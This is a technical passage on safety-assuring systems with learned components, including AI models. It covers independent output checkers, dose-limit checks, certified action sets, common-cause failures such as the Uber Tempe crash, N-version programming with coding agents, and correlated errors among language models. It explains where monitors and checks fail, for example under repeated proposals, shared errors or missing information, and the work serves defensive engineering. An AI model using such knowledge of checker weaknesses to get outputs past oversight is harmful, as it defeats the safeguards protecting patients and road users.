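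The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard also warned that false alarms undermine users' confidence and reduce efficiency. It suggested that repeated takeovers during one mission may mean the complex function isn't working properly. A designer can therefore set a limit on takeovers, such as three in an hour, after which the learned component stays switched off until an engineer has found the cause.

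## Checking outputs independently

Run-time monitoring suits errors that take time to cause harm, but a drug dose or a signed document can cause harm as soon as it leaves the system. Designers need a checker for such outputs. The checker can be much simpler than the component it checks, because testing an answer often takes less work than finding one.

### Why checking is often easier

Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications by the schoolbook method, but checking a proposed answer can take three million. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a test that Freivalds published in 1977. Given matrices A and B and a proposed product C, the checker draws a column t of random zeros and ones, computes A × (B × t) and C × t, and accepts C if the results match.

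A correct C always passes, while a wrong C passes at most half the time. If C is wrong, AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in column k. Switching the k-th number in t between 0 and 1 changes one of the compared results by exactly that entry, so at most one of the two choices can hide the error. Twenty rounds with fresh columns take 6% of the original work and let a wrong answer through less than once in a million times.

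The guarantee holds for any source of C, including a careless program, a language model or an attacker, as long as the source commits to C before the checker draws its columns. A source that knew the columns first could construct a wrong answer that passes. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise conclude that it doesn't matter how a plan, schedule or piece of program code was produced if it satisfies a tool that engineers have assured by conventional methods.

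Some programs make their results easier to check by returning evidence with them. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) calls this evidence a witness, and a program that supplies one a certifying algorithm. But not every claim has a convenient witness. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that each true claim needs a witness of limited length, and that a single procedure must be able to test every witness in limited time.

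Claims that something is the best, or that nothing of some kind exists, often fail this condition. Anyone can check that a delivery route visits every address and is 400 km long, but showing that no shorter route exists may be as hard as the original problem. *The Refutation Gap* reports this imbalance in its own project, where three layers of verification covered the objects the software had constructed, but 121 claims that an object was the best possible relied solely on the solver's output.

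The main hazard of the self-driving car, a false report that the road is clear, has the same form. Another sensor can check a reported pedestrian at the location given, but a report that the road is clear covers every location, so checking any one of them cannot confirm it.

Language models also seem better at checking solutions than at solving problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, their judgments agreed with those of human annotators more often than their steps were right. A model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were right, so the gap shows some ability to spot errors. However, a model judging its own work is a poor example of an independent check.

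### What independence requires

A checker that shares the component's mistake will approve it. Designers can separate the two in their specification, data, code, team and execution.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes a requirement, which people usually state in ordinary language, from its formalization, which a program can test. A checker may test the formalization perfectly but miss a part of the requirement that the formalization omits. If engineers write the checker's rules from the same document that guided the choice of training data, an omission in that document affects both the rules and the data. Deriving the rules from the hazard analysis avoids this, although someone still has to judge whether they capture the requirement.

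A checker with separate data doesn't rely on the component's model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise several proposed safety layers for self-driving cars because they test planned movements against the main system's own model of its surroundings. If that model lacks a pedestrian, the safety layer can't protect them. A layer with its own sensors, or at least its own perception software, might do better. It could also be simpler, because the main system has to distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist to predict their movements, whereas the safety layer could draw a cautious box around any object. In one of their examples, the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the safety layer detects an unidentified obstruction and changes lanes. However, two models of the same street will sometimes disagree for no good reason and cause false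 alarms.

The checker's code needs its own tests, even if engineers have proved it correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build formally verified checkers for programs that solve logic problems. When two exit commands in one checker were deliberately swapped, the altered version still passed its proof but printed "verified" whenever it rejected something. The proof evidently covered the decision but not the message. A simple precaution is to test every checker on outputs known to be bad, before use and regularly afterwards.

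NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* cites a definition from the engineering body IEEE that divides a verification team's independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. The team should form its own view of the product, report to different managers than the developers do, and control its own budget. In a hospital, this could mean that the pharmacy, rather than the vendor, sets the limits for a dosing system.

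Separate execution means running the check where the component can't influence the result. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, evidence that an agent produces about its own work doesn't count. A separate agent rebuilds the software from a clean state, reruns the tests, compares the resulting files bit for bit, and often writes a new counterexample. A checker used during operation should also read the exact output that the next part of the system will use, because a component could otherwise submit one version for checking and release another.

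Tan treats independence as good practice but not a strict requirement. If someone has proved that a checker accepts only outputs that meet its specification, the guarantee holds even if the learned component wrote the checker. Separate code and a separate team therefore matter most when confidence in the checker rests on testing and review. A proof about the checker does not remove the need for separate data or a sound specification, because it assumes both.

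### Exact tests against a specification

Checks can be ordered from strongest to weakest by what a pass guarantees: exact tests, limits and rules, comparisons with other data, statistical tests, and second opinions. Tan warns against ranking these guarantees on a single scale, since an exact test of a narrow specification isn't necessarily stronger than a statistical test of a broad one.

An exact test guarantees that any output the checker accepts meets the specification. This guarantee holds for each output, whatever the component's error rate. One of the checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* tests claims that a set of logical constraints has no solution. The checker's correctness proof starts from the raw bytes of the input file, so a misread file can't lead to a wrong acceptance. If the checker encounters anything unusual, such as a malformed step, it switches from its fast method to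 a slower exact one.

An exact test may reject good outputs, which wastes time but doesn't reduce safety. It passes only errors that the specification doesn't cover. A checker for hospital rotas can confirm that no nurse works two night shifts in a row, but it will accept a rota that includes a nurse who is on holiday if nobody wrote a rule about holidays.

Tan tried the approach on part of an aircraft wing's main beam. An AI system wrote the program that defines the part's shape, and the shape passed all 23 geometric checks on the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. The results looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same on a finer calculation grid, so the procedure referred the stress criteria to an engineer instead of passing them.

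Bloomfield and Rushby describe using a language model to write the formal specification. The model translates a description into formal language, a verification tool reports any problem it finds, and the model tries again until the tool accepts the result. This can remove contradictions, but a consistent specification can still misstate what the customer wanted, so a person has to compare the two.

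### Limits and rules

Even when nobody can specify a correct answer, a checker may be able to reject impossible or dangerous ones. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a commercial system in which learned models propose actions for engineering software and spacecraft operations. A rules program checks each consequential action against hard limits, using records that include units, and blocks any action that breaches a limit, however good it otherwise looks. A validated physical simulation or algorithm then makes the final decision. Such a simulation covers more than a list of limits, but only within the conditions for which engineers validated it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a lopsided airplane, a design so unusual that an aerodynamic simulator may fail on it.

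Limits on a component's authority don't stop errors that fall within those limits. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, put five rule-based gates around language models that give clinical advice. The gates checked, for example, whether the answer had the required form and whether the model had exceeded its authority. When the system deferred rejected answers to a clinician, rule violations reached the user in at most 6% of cases for each of the five models tested. Without deferral, the figure ranged from 0% to 50%, because the system still sent out failed answers it couldn't repair. With the gates in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5 delivered over 99% of its answers, while the much smaller Qwen 7B delivered fewer than half.

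An emergency physician then reviewed a sample of 30 answers that the gates had allowed in a larger test and rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The five included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an inappropriate drug. One reviewer and 30 answers are too few to estimate the rate of potentially harmful answers precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%, but it is clearly not zero, even though the gates let no rule violations through in that test.

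### A dose check worked through

Suppose a learned component proposes an infusion for a baby in intensive care. A conventional program can then convert the proposed pump rate into a dose per kilogram and compare it with a limit for that drug. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, set and tested such limits for the pumps of a neonatal unit in Helsinki. People programmed those pumps, but the same check works on a model's proposal.

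In this unit, the highest usual dose of fentanyl, a strong painkiller, is 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, and the limit is 10% higher, at 2.2. A 3.5 kg baby who needs 1 microgram per kilogram per hour from a solution of 5 micrograms per millilitre should receive 1 × 3.5 / 5 = 0.7 ml per hour. If a misplaced decimal point changes the rate to 7 ml per hour, the dose becomes 10 micrograms per kilogram per hour, and the program rejects it.

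Suppose the baby needs dopamine, which supports blood pressure, at 1.05 ml per hour, but the component proposes that rate for fentanyl. The dose would be 1.05 × 5 / 3.5 = 1.5 micrograms per kilogram per hour. This is an ordinary dose of fentanyl, so the program accepts it. The baby gets a painkiller it doesn't need and no dopamine.

Kuitunen and colleagues programmed 226 such cases, using four drugs and two imaginary babies.

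| Rate entered | Cases | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 32 | 0 |
| Ten times too high | 32 | 32 |
| Five times too high | 32 | 26 |
| Twice too high | 32 | 12 |
| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 |

Smaller errors pass because the limit must allow the highest dose any patient might need. The limit for dopamine is 16.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, so a baby on 2 micrograms could receive eight times the intended dose without an alert. An error in the baby's weight can also defeat the check if the component and the program both use that weight. The program should therefore read the weight from its own source, such as the scales.

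The researchers chose these test cases, so the proportions don't show how many real errors the limits would stop, which depends on the errors a hospital makes. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* cites, and partly disputes, a widely accepted figure that limits would stop 28% of intravenous medication errors. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey that found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. Pumps with dose limits but no connection to other systems would have prevented only one of these errors. The check is still worth having because it takes little effort and tenfold overdoses are among the most dangerous errors.

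Designers can also reduce errors by giving the component less to do. *User Beware* explains that language models produce doses by matching patterns in text, not by calculating, and that identical questions can return meaningfully different answers. Tan argues that an AI generator adds nothing where the checker would only repeat its calculation. The component could therefore propose only a drug and a dose per kilogram, and leave the arithmetic to the conventional program. This prevents the component from making errors in converting the dose into a rate, but does not catch a wrong choice of drug.

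### Comparison with another source

To catch the wrong drug, the checker needs information beyond the dose limits. Kuitunen and colleagues suggest linking the pumps to the electronic prescription record, which would expose a pump set for fentanyl when the doctor had ordered dopamine.

A comparison misses any error that both sources contain. The Helsinki unit had 21 reports of wrong infusion rates, and the researchers could identify the mechanism in 11 of them. Three were decimal errors in programming the pump, which a link between the pump and the prescription record would catch. Another three were decimal errors in the doctor's order, which the link would miss because the pump would match the record. If the learned component writes the prescription itself, the record will contain any error the component makes, so the checker needs something the component didn't produce, such as the diagnosis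 and a list of drugs that the hospital uses for it.

A checker that compares a camera's distance estimate with lidar has to tolerate some disagreement, because the two sensors never match exactly, so errors smaller than the permitted difference also pass. As with the two sensors of the revised MCAS, a disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong, so the checker needs a response that is safe either way. The link between the sources can also fail. Kuitunen and colleagues mention outdated drug lists, drugs missing from one of the systems, and dose units that differ between systems.

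### Statistical tests and second opinions

When experts can judge a sample of outputs but not every output in time, engineers can combine signals such as test results and consistency measures into a score and choose a threshold that keeps errors among accepted outputs rare. Tan applies the same 3/n estimate that limits the testing of confidence scores. If engineers fix the threshold in advance, about 300 accepted outputs without an error are enough to show that at most 1% are wrong. If only half the outputs pass the threshold, experts have to label about 600.

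Even then, the check lets individual errors through at the permitted rate, and its guarantee covers only one population of cases and one version of the component. Engineers have to recalibrate the check after any material change in either. A one-off decision has no population to sample, and Tan's framework rules out this kind of check for it.

Another model's opinion is the weakest check, because two models can agree when both have learned the same mistake, and research has found that the errors of different language models often coincide. Tan accepts agreement as one input to a calibrated score, but not as a guarantee. In the clinical study by Wu and colleagues, a model used to predict which cases needed extra scrutiny had an AUROC of 0.632, where guessing gives 0.5, and it gave no benefit beyond the rules. Asking the same model several times exposes answers that vary, but not an error that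 it repeats consistently.

Bloomfield and Rushby are also wary of guardrails trained into the language model itself. These rely on the model's own understanding of the situation, so an error in that understanding affects them too. The guardrails may help, but nobody can show by how much, and Bloomfield and Rushby fear that developers who trust them will drop external checks.

### What repeated tries do to a check

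Any check that sometimes errs at random gets weaker if the component can try again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, analyse a checker that tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits 5% of bad ones. The component submits proposals until the checker admits one, and the system carries it out. If every proposal is bad and the tests err independently, the chance that a bad action gets through after k tries is

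1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

| Tries | Independent errors | Worst case | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The last two columns show the results without assuming independence. In the worst case, the errors never overlap, so their chances add up until they reach 1. If the test errs on all the proposals or on none, trying again doesn't help the component. Real checkers usually fall between these two cases, and designers seldom know where.

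Many systems generate several candidates and keep the best, or ask a language model to revise a rejected answer. Even if the component isn't deceptive, this gives the checker more chances to accept a bad output. One remedy is to cap the number of tries and tighten the test to match, though a stricter test also rejects more good proposals. To keep the total risk at or below 5% over 50 tries, whatever the dependence between errors, each test may accept at most 0.1% of bad proposals.

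### Certifying all permitted actions at once

Wan and colleagues propose a different remedy. The checker uses its own observations to work out the whole set of actions it can certify as safe, instead of judging proposals one by one. An action counts as safe if it breaks no rule and leaves the fallback able to take over. The system carries out a proposal only if it belongs to this set, and otherwise hands control to the fallback.

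Suppose a car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², so that stopping from speed v takes 0.5v + v²/12 metres. The radar shows an obstacle between 20 m and 24 m away. The car could stop in 20 m from 12.7 m/s, and in 24 m from 14.2 m/s. Since the checker can't rule out 20 m, it certifies only speeds up to 12.7 m/s. It rejects 14 m/s no matter how many times the learned component proposes it.

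A checker that took a fresh, noisy reading for each proposal could approve an unsafe speed after repeated attempts. If the obstacle is 20 m away and one reading in 20 is high enough to permit 14 m/s, a system that proposes that speed ten times a second has a 92% chance of getting at least one approval within five seconds.

With a certified set, an unsafe action can be carried out only if the set contains one, which in this example requires the obstacle to be closer than 20 m. Wan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the probability of carrying out an unsafe action equals the probability that the set contains one, because some component could pick it. So a limit on the risk of carrying out an unsafe action holds for every possible component only if the same limit holds for the risk that the set contains one.

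For a whole run, they show that

P(a safety rule is broken) ≤ Γ + Σₜ εₜ + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the checker's range of possible states. The term εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the checker's computation allows an action that isn't safe throughout that range. The term η is the remaining risk in the engineers' advance proof about the fallback. If the computation is exact and uses no random sampling, every εₜ is zero and only Γ + η remains.

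None of these terms depends on the learned component, so engineers can replace it without redoing the safety argument, as in a Simplex system, even in the middle of a run. A poor component causes more refusals and more frequent use of the fallback, but the limit on the risk stays the same. The result depends on the following assumptions.

- Every action passes through the check, with no other route to the machinery.
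- The component can't enlarge the certified set. It may suggest leaving actions out, which does no harm, but a rule that waives the check when the component reports high confidence would destroy the guarantee.
- Engineers have shown in advance that certified actions and the fallback together keep the system safe, except with probability η, whatever the component does.
- The probabilities Γ and εₜ hold for every component. A range calibrated on the behaviour of one controller, as in some uses of conformal prediction, doesn't satisfy this by itself.
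- A technical condition makes the probabilities well defined. It holds automatically if the list of possible actions is finite.

The analysis covers a single check on a single route to the machinery, and the calculation would need reworking for several checks or routes. It also does not explain how to compute which actions are safe, which is often the hardest part. Wan and colleagues show that Simplex and barrier filters are special cases of the theorem, so for these methods it mostly confirms existing practice. It adds protection against components that try repeatedly and allows for uncertainty about the state.

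The certified set accounts for repeated tries within one decision, but risk still builds up over time. If a car makes 36,000 decisions an hour and each set has a one in a million chance of being faulty, the upper bound on the chance of at least one faulty set in an hour is 3.6%. Wan and colleagues therefore prefer a range that is valid for the whole run. The range also has to cover all measured quantities together. If 13 independent quantities each have a 95% chance of being within their own range, the chance that all 13 are within range is 0.95¹³, or 51%.

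### When two situations look alike

The second theorem concerns a checker that can't distinguish between two situations. For example, two children with diabetes may have the same weight and the same high blood sugar, but one had an insulin injection an hour ago that is still working, and the other has had none since the morning. A further dose is right for the second child but could push the first child's blood sugar dangerously low. If the checker receives only blood sugar and weight, it must either approve the dose for both children or refuse it for both, or, if it decides at random, approve it with the same probability for each.

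Wan and colleagues express this as

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the probability of certifying something unsafe for the first child and β the probability of refusing the right dose for the second. The term δ measures how well the checker's observations separate the two cases, from 0 when they are indistinguishable to 1 when they never overlap. With δ = 0, a checker that refuses the second child at most 10% of the time must approve the dangerous dose for the first at least 90% of the time. No software can get round this, since it would have to respond differently to identical information.

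Partial information helps, though sometimes less than the formula implies. Suppose records show the injection for 80% of the children who recently had one and are otherwise blank, so δ is 0.8. A checker that approves the dose whenever the record is blank makes a dangerous approval for 20% of the children who had an injection. To cut that to 1%, it could approve only one in 20 blank records, but it would then refuse 95% of the children who need the dose.

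Missing information of this kind affects language models in practice. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* reports tests in which models advised on high blood sugar in children. With a basic question, the share of answers with a potential safety failure ranged from 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT. When the question mentioned a recent injection or meal, these failures were very rare. The models could evidently use this information once they had it, and either the model or a checker can ask for it when it is missing.

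Repeating a measurement doesn't help if it carries no information about the difference that matters. A hundred blood sugar readings taken at the same moment won't reveal whether a patient has injected insulin. Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, prove a version of this for a general class of measurements, in which some actions can't be certified however many observations the checker collects. Designers should therefore list the situations that need different actions, then choose sensors and records that let the checker tell them apart.

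If no such observation is available, Wan, Xie and their co-authors leave designers three options. They can exclude the ambiguous case in advance, for instance by using the system only before breakfast in children who have had no extra insulin overnight. They can permit only actions that are safe in both cases, such as giving the child water and testing again in an hour. Or they can have the system refuse every proposal and call the fallback, here a nurse who can ask when the last injection was.

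## Failures that component and checker share

The insulin dose checker lacked a fact that its designers could have supplied. The problem is harder for a self-driving car, because a checker of its planned movements needs complete information about the road, and learned perception usually provides at least part of it.

Bloomfield and Rushby call an automated vehicle's picture of its surroundings the local model. It contains the road layout, the other vehicles, the pedestrians and their likely intentions. A separate domain model describes how these things move, including braking distances and human reaction times. Engineers can write and verify the domain model, but a checker that uses it cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from the local model.

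A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two supposedly separate parts fail together. For example, a single missed pedestrian can lead the planning component to propose an unsafe movement and the checker to accept it.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash of March 2018 shows how widely one unstable perception output can affect a system. A Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system was travelling at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona, at night when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct how the software classified her and predicted her path.

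| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
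| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal, for instance, was to drive along its lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted it would stay where it was. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which showed that the woman was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

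By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 46 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash and could have stopped in time by braking at a little over 4 m/s². But the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have required braking harder than the 7 m/s² its designers allowed.

At that point the software suppressed emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the human operator take over, but the software gave the operator no alert during it. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start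 of the delay would not have stopped the car in time, but it would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to below 20 if the brakes had taken hold at once.

Two other safeguards did not depend on Uber's local model. One was the Volvo's factory emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The other safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone.

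The rest of the car's protection, path prediction and hazard avoidance, relied on the same classifications, so the unstable classification disabled both. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to brake hard even when it can only soften a collision, and to leave Volvo's system available. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible for this scene, but Uber made the changes knowing how this crash happened, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other scenes.

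### Eight arrangements of the parts

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures for systems with learned perception and learned control. They use "guard" for a part that checks or overrides the learned parts, and they consider a system assured if there is good reason to believe it will very rarely or never cause certain harms.

| | Learned perception | Guard on planned actions | Conventional backup guard | Verdict |
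|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One system | None | None | Not assured |
| 2 | One system | None | Yes | Assured |
| 3 | One system | Uses the same local model | None | Not assured |
| 4 | One system | Uses the same local model | Yes | Assured |
| 5 | Two systems, each with its own local model | Uses the second model | None | Not assured |
| 6 | Two systems feeding one local model | Uses the joint model | None | Weakly assured |
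| 7 | Two systems feeding one local model | Uses the joint model | Yes | Assured |
| 8 | Two systems feeding one local model | Uses the joint model | Several, each for particular conditions | Assured |

The verdict depends on the backup guard because the guard uses no learned components for perception or action. The assurance covers only the hazards the guard can detect, which for a car on a city street may be little more than an obstacle straight ahead.

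In design 3, the guard on planned actions is conventional software that engineers can prove correct, but the system is not assured because the guard takes its local model from the learned perception it is supposed to protect against. Uber's car, with its factory brakes switched off, resembled this design. Design 4 adds a conventional backup, which restores the assurance. The guard on planned actions is still useful in that design because it reduces how often the backup has to act.

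Designs 5 and 6 both add a second, separately developed perception system. Bloomfield and Rushby consider separate local models unassured unless something compares them, and a joint model weakly assured because two diverse systems contributed to it. This distinction is debatable, because the same argument from diversity applies to separate models: the car hits an undetected pedestrian only if both systems miss them. Merging the models can also introduce errors, as it did in Uber's car. Neither design supports a strong claim without a backup.

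Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a better way to merge perception systems. The software starts from its local model, predicts what the sensors should report next, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong, whereas most perception software works from sensor data towards a list of objects. A large prediction error triggers slower and more thorough reasoning. If a vehicle that the software has tracked for some time suddenly disappears, the software can infer that something undetected now hides it, such as a white truck against clouds, add the truck to the local model and change lanes as a precaution. This method keeps the accumulated history that Uber's software discarded, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to justify only modest confidence.

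Design 8 replaces the single backup with several, each suited to a narrow set of conditions. In dense traffic the backup might be forward radar with emergency braking. On a highway it might be cameras with conventional image processing, which see further ahead and let the vehicle slow down earlier. An assured detector has to recognise the current conditions and select the right backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without machine learning, but the design is still a proposal.

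### What the weaker layers contribute

Nuclear power stations have long combined strong and weak layers in this way. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes and keeps it running within that range. If a safety parameter is still violated, a shutdown system starts a safe shutdown.

Only the shutdown system has to guarantee that the plant meets its dependability targets. The limitation system is carefully built and differs from the shutdown system in function and construction, but the safety argument does not depend on the two failing independently. The limitation system is valuable because it almost certainly reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

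A car could have the same ladder, with a learned driving system, a separate learned system focused on safety, and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the driving system alone would trigger the emergency brake once every 50 hours, and the safety system resolves nine in ten of these situations early by slowing down or changing lanes. The emergency brake then acts once every 500 hours, which passengers may tolerate even if it brakes harshly.

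The claim that one layer reduces the demands on another can be tested, because events that occur every few hundred hours are frequent enough to count across a fleet. But the remaining demands may be the hardest ones. Even if a designer has measured how well the emergency brake handles all events that occur every 50 hours, it may not handle the remaining tenth equally well.

### Why diversity does not multiply reliability

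A bolder argument is that diversity itself provides assurance. If two systems each fail on one demand in 10,000, and fail independently, they fail together on one demand in 100 million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸). Combining two systems whose reliability can be tested would then produce a system far more reliable than testing could establish.

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if a failure of one system doesn't make a failure of the other more likely. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is hard, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes in heavy rain, and each system fails on 10% of hard scenes and on no others. Each system then fails on one scene in 10,000, as before. But both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of the hard scenes, or one in 100,000 of all scenes. That is 1,000 times the rate that multiplying gives, even though the two systems fail independently on any particular scene.

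In general, if p is the chance of failure on a given scene and is the same for both systems,

P(both fail) = (average of p)² + variance of p

The variance is zero only if every scene is equally hard. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that scenes in real driving are far from equally hard. Hard cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers collect more of them, and some are so strange that no test set is likely to include them. They give the example of a pedestrian who was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise driverless taxi.

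In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that systems fail independently at very high levels of reliability. By the 3/n rule, showing that a pair of systems fails together on at most one demand in 100 million takes about 300 million demands without a joint failure, as many as it would take to show the same failure rate for a single system.

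Diversity still helps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of perception systems are generally more reliable than their individual members, and they think engineers can validate modest confidence in independence. Showing how much a particular pair gains from diversity is difficult.

### Programs written by separate people and agents

The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

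Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters ran it on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

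Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail on about 126 tests. Two or more failed on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment contained 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Programs from the two universities had faults in common. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

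Advocates of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused some of them of misstating it. The original paper warned that the result came from a single small application, and it rejected only the calculation that assumes versions fail independently, not N-version programming itself.

Some systems use two versions without voting. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, which disconnects its slat and flap control if two programs disagree, and Swedish railways, where disagreement turns the signals red. This arrangement misses only failures in which both programs give matching wrong outputs. It also needs a safe response to disagreement, which a railway has but a car in fast traffic may not.

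*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 initial tests. Of those 48 versions, 27 never failed in a million further tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

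Many of the agents made the same mistake in implementing the specification's test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The result depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but these agents' versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agent tools.

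Majority voting still helped. The team evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the technique. But much of the improvement comes from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. The worst group still failed on 419 tests, because voting cannot remove a mistake that most of a group's members share.

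In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When one model wrote all the versions, the figure was below 30%. Using different models mattered much more than varying the programming language or the prompt.

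### AI models that make the same errors

Using one model to check another relies on the two making different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

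Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. If a designer replaces both the component and the checker with more accurate models, the component will make fewer errors, but the checker may catch a smaller share of them.

Suppose a checker answers each question itself and approves the component's answer if the two match. If the checker is also wrong on half of the questions that the component gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of the component's errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

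Adding more models to a vote does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models which erred on a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose the same answer. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar result for 17 models that answer questions about images. Voting scored 86.7%, against 86.3% for the best model, and related models sometimes outvoted the best model when it was correct.

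*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports how often all three models in a group gave the same wrong answer to a question. This happened on an average of 5.9% of questions when the models answered without retrieved documents and 6.5% when they had them. A hospital that treated unanimous answers as correct would act on all of these errors.

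Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, looked for questions that every model gets wrong, because no vote or choice among the models' answers can succeed on them. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%.

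Such joint failures may not show up in pairwise figures. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and any two models have exactly one error in common. If the models miss questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4 respectively, all three fail on question 1, but if they miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, they never all fail on the same question. The pairwise figures are the same in both cases, so a designer who plans to rely on several models has to measure how often all of them fail together.

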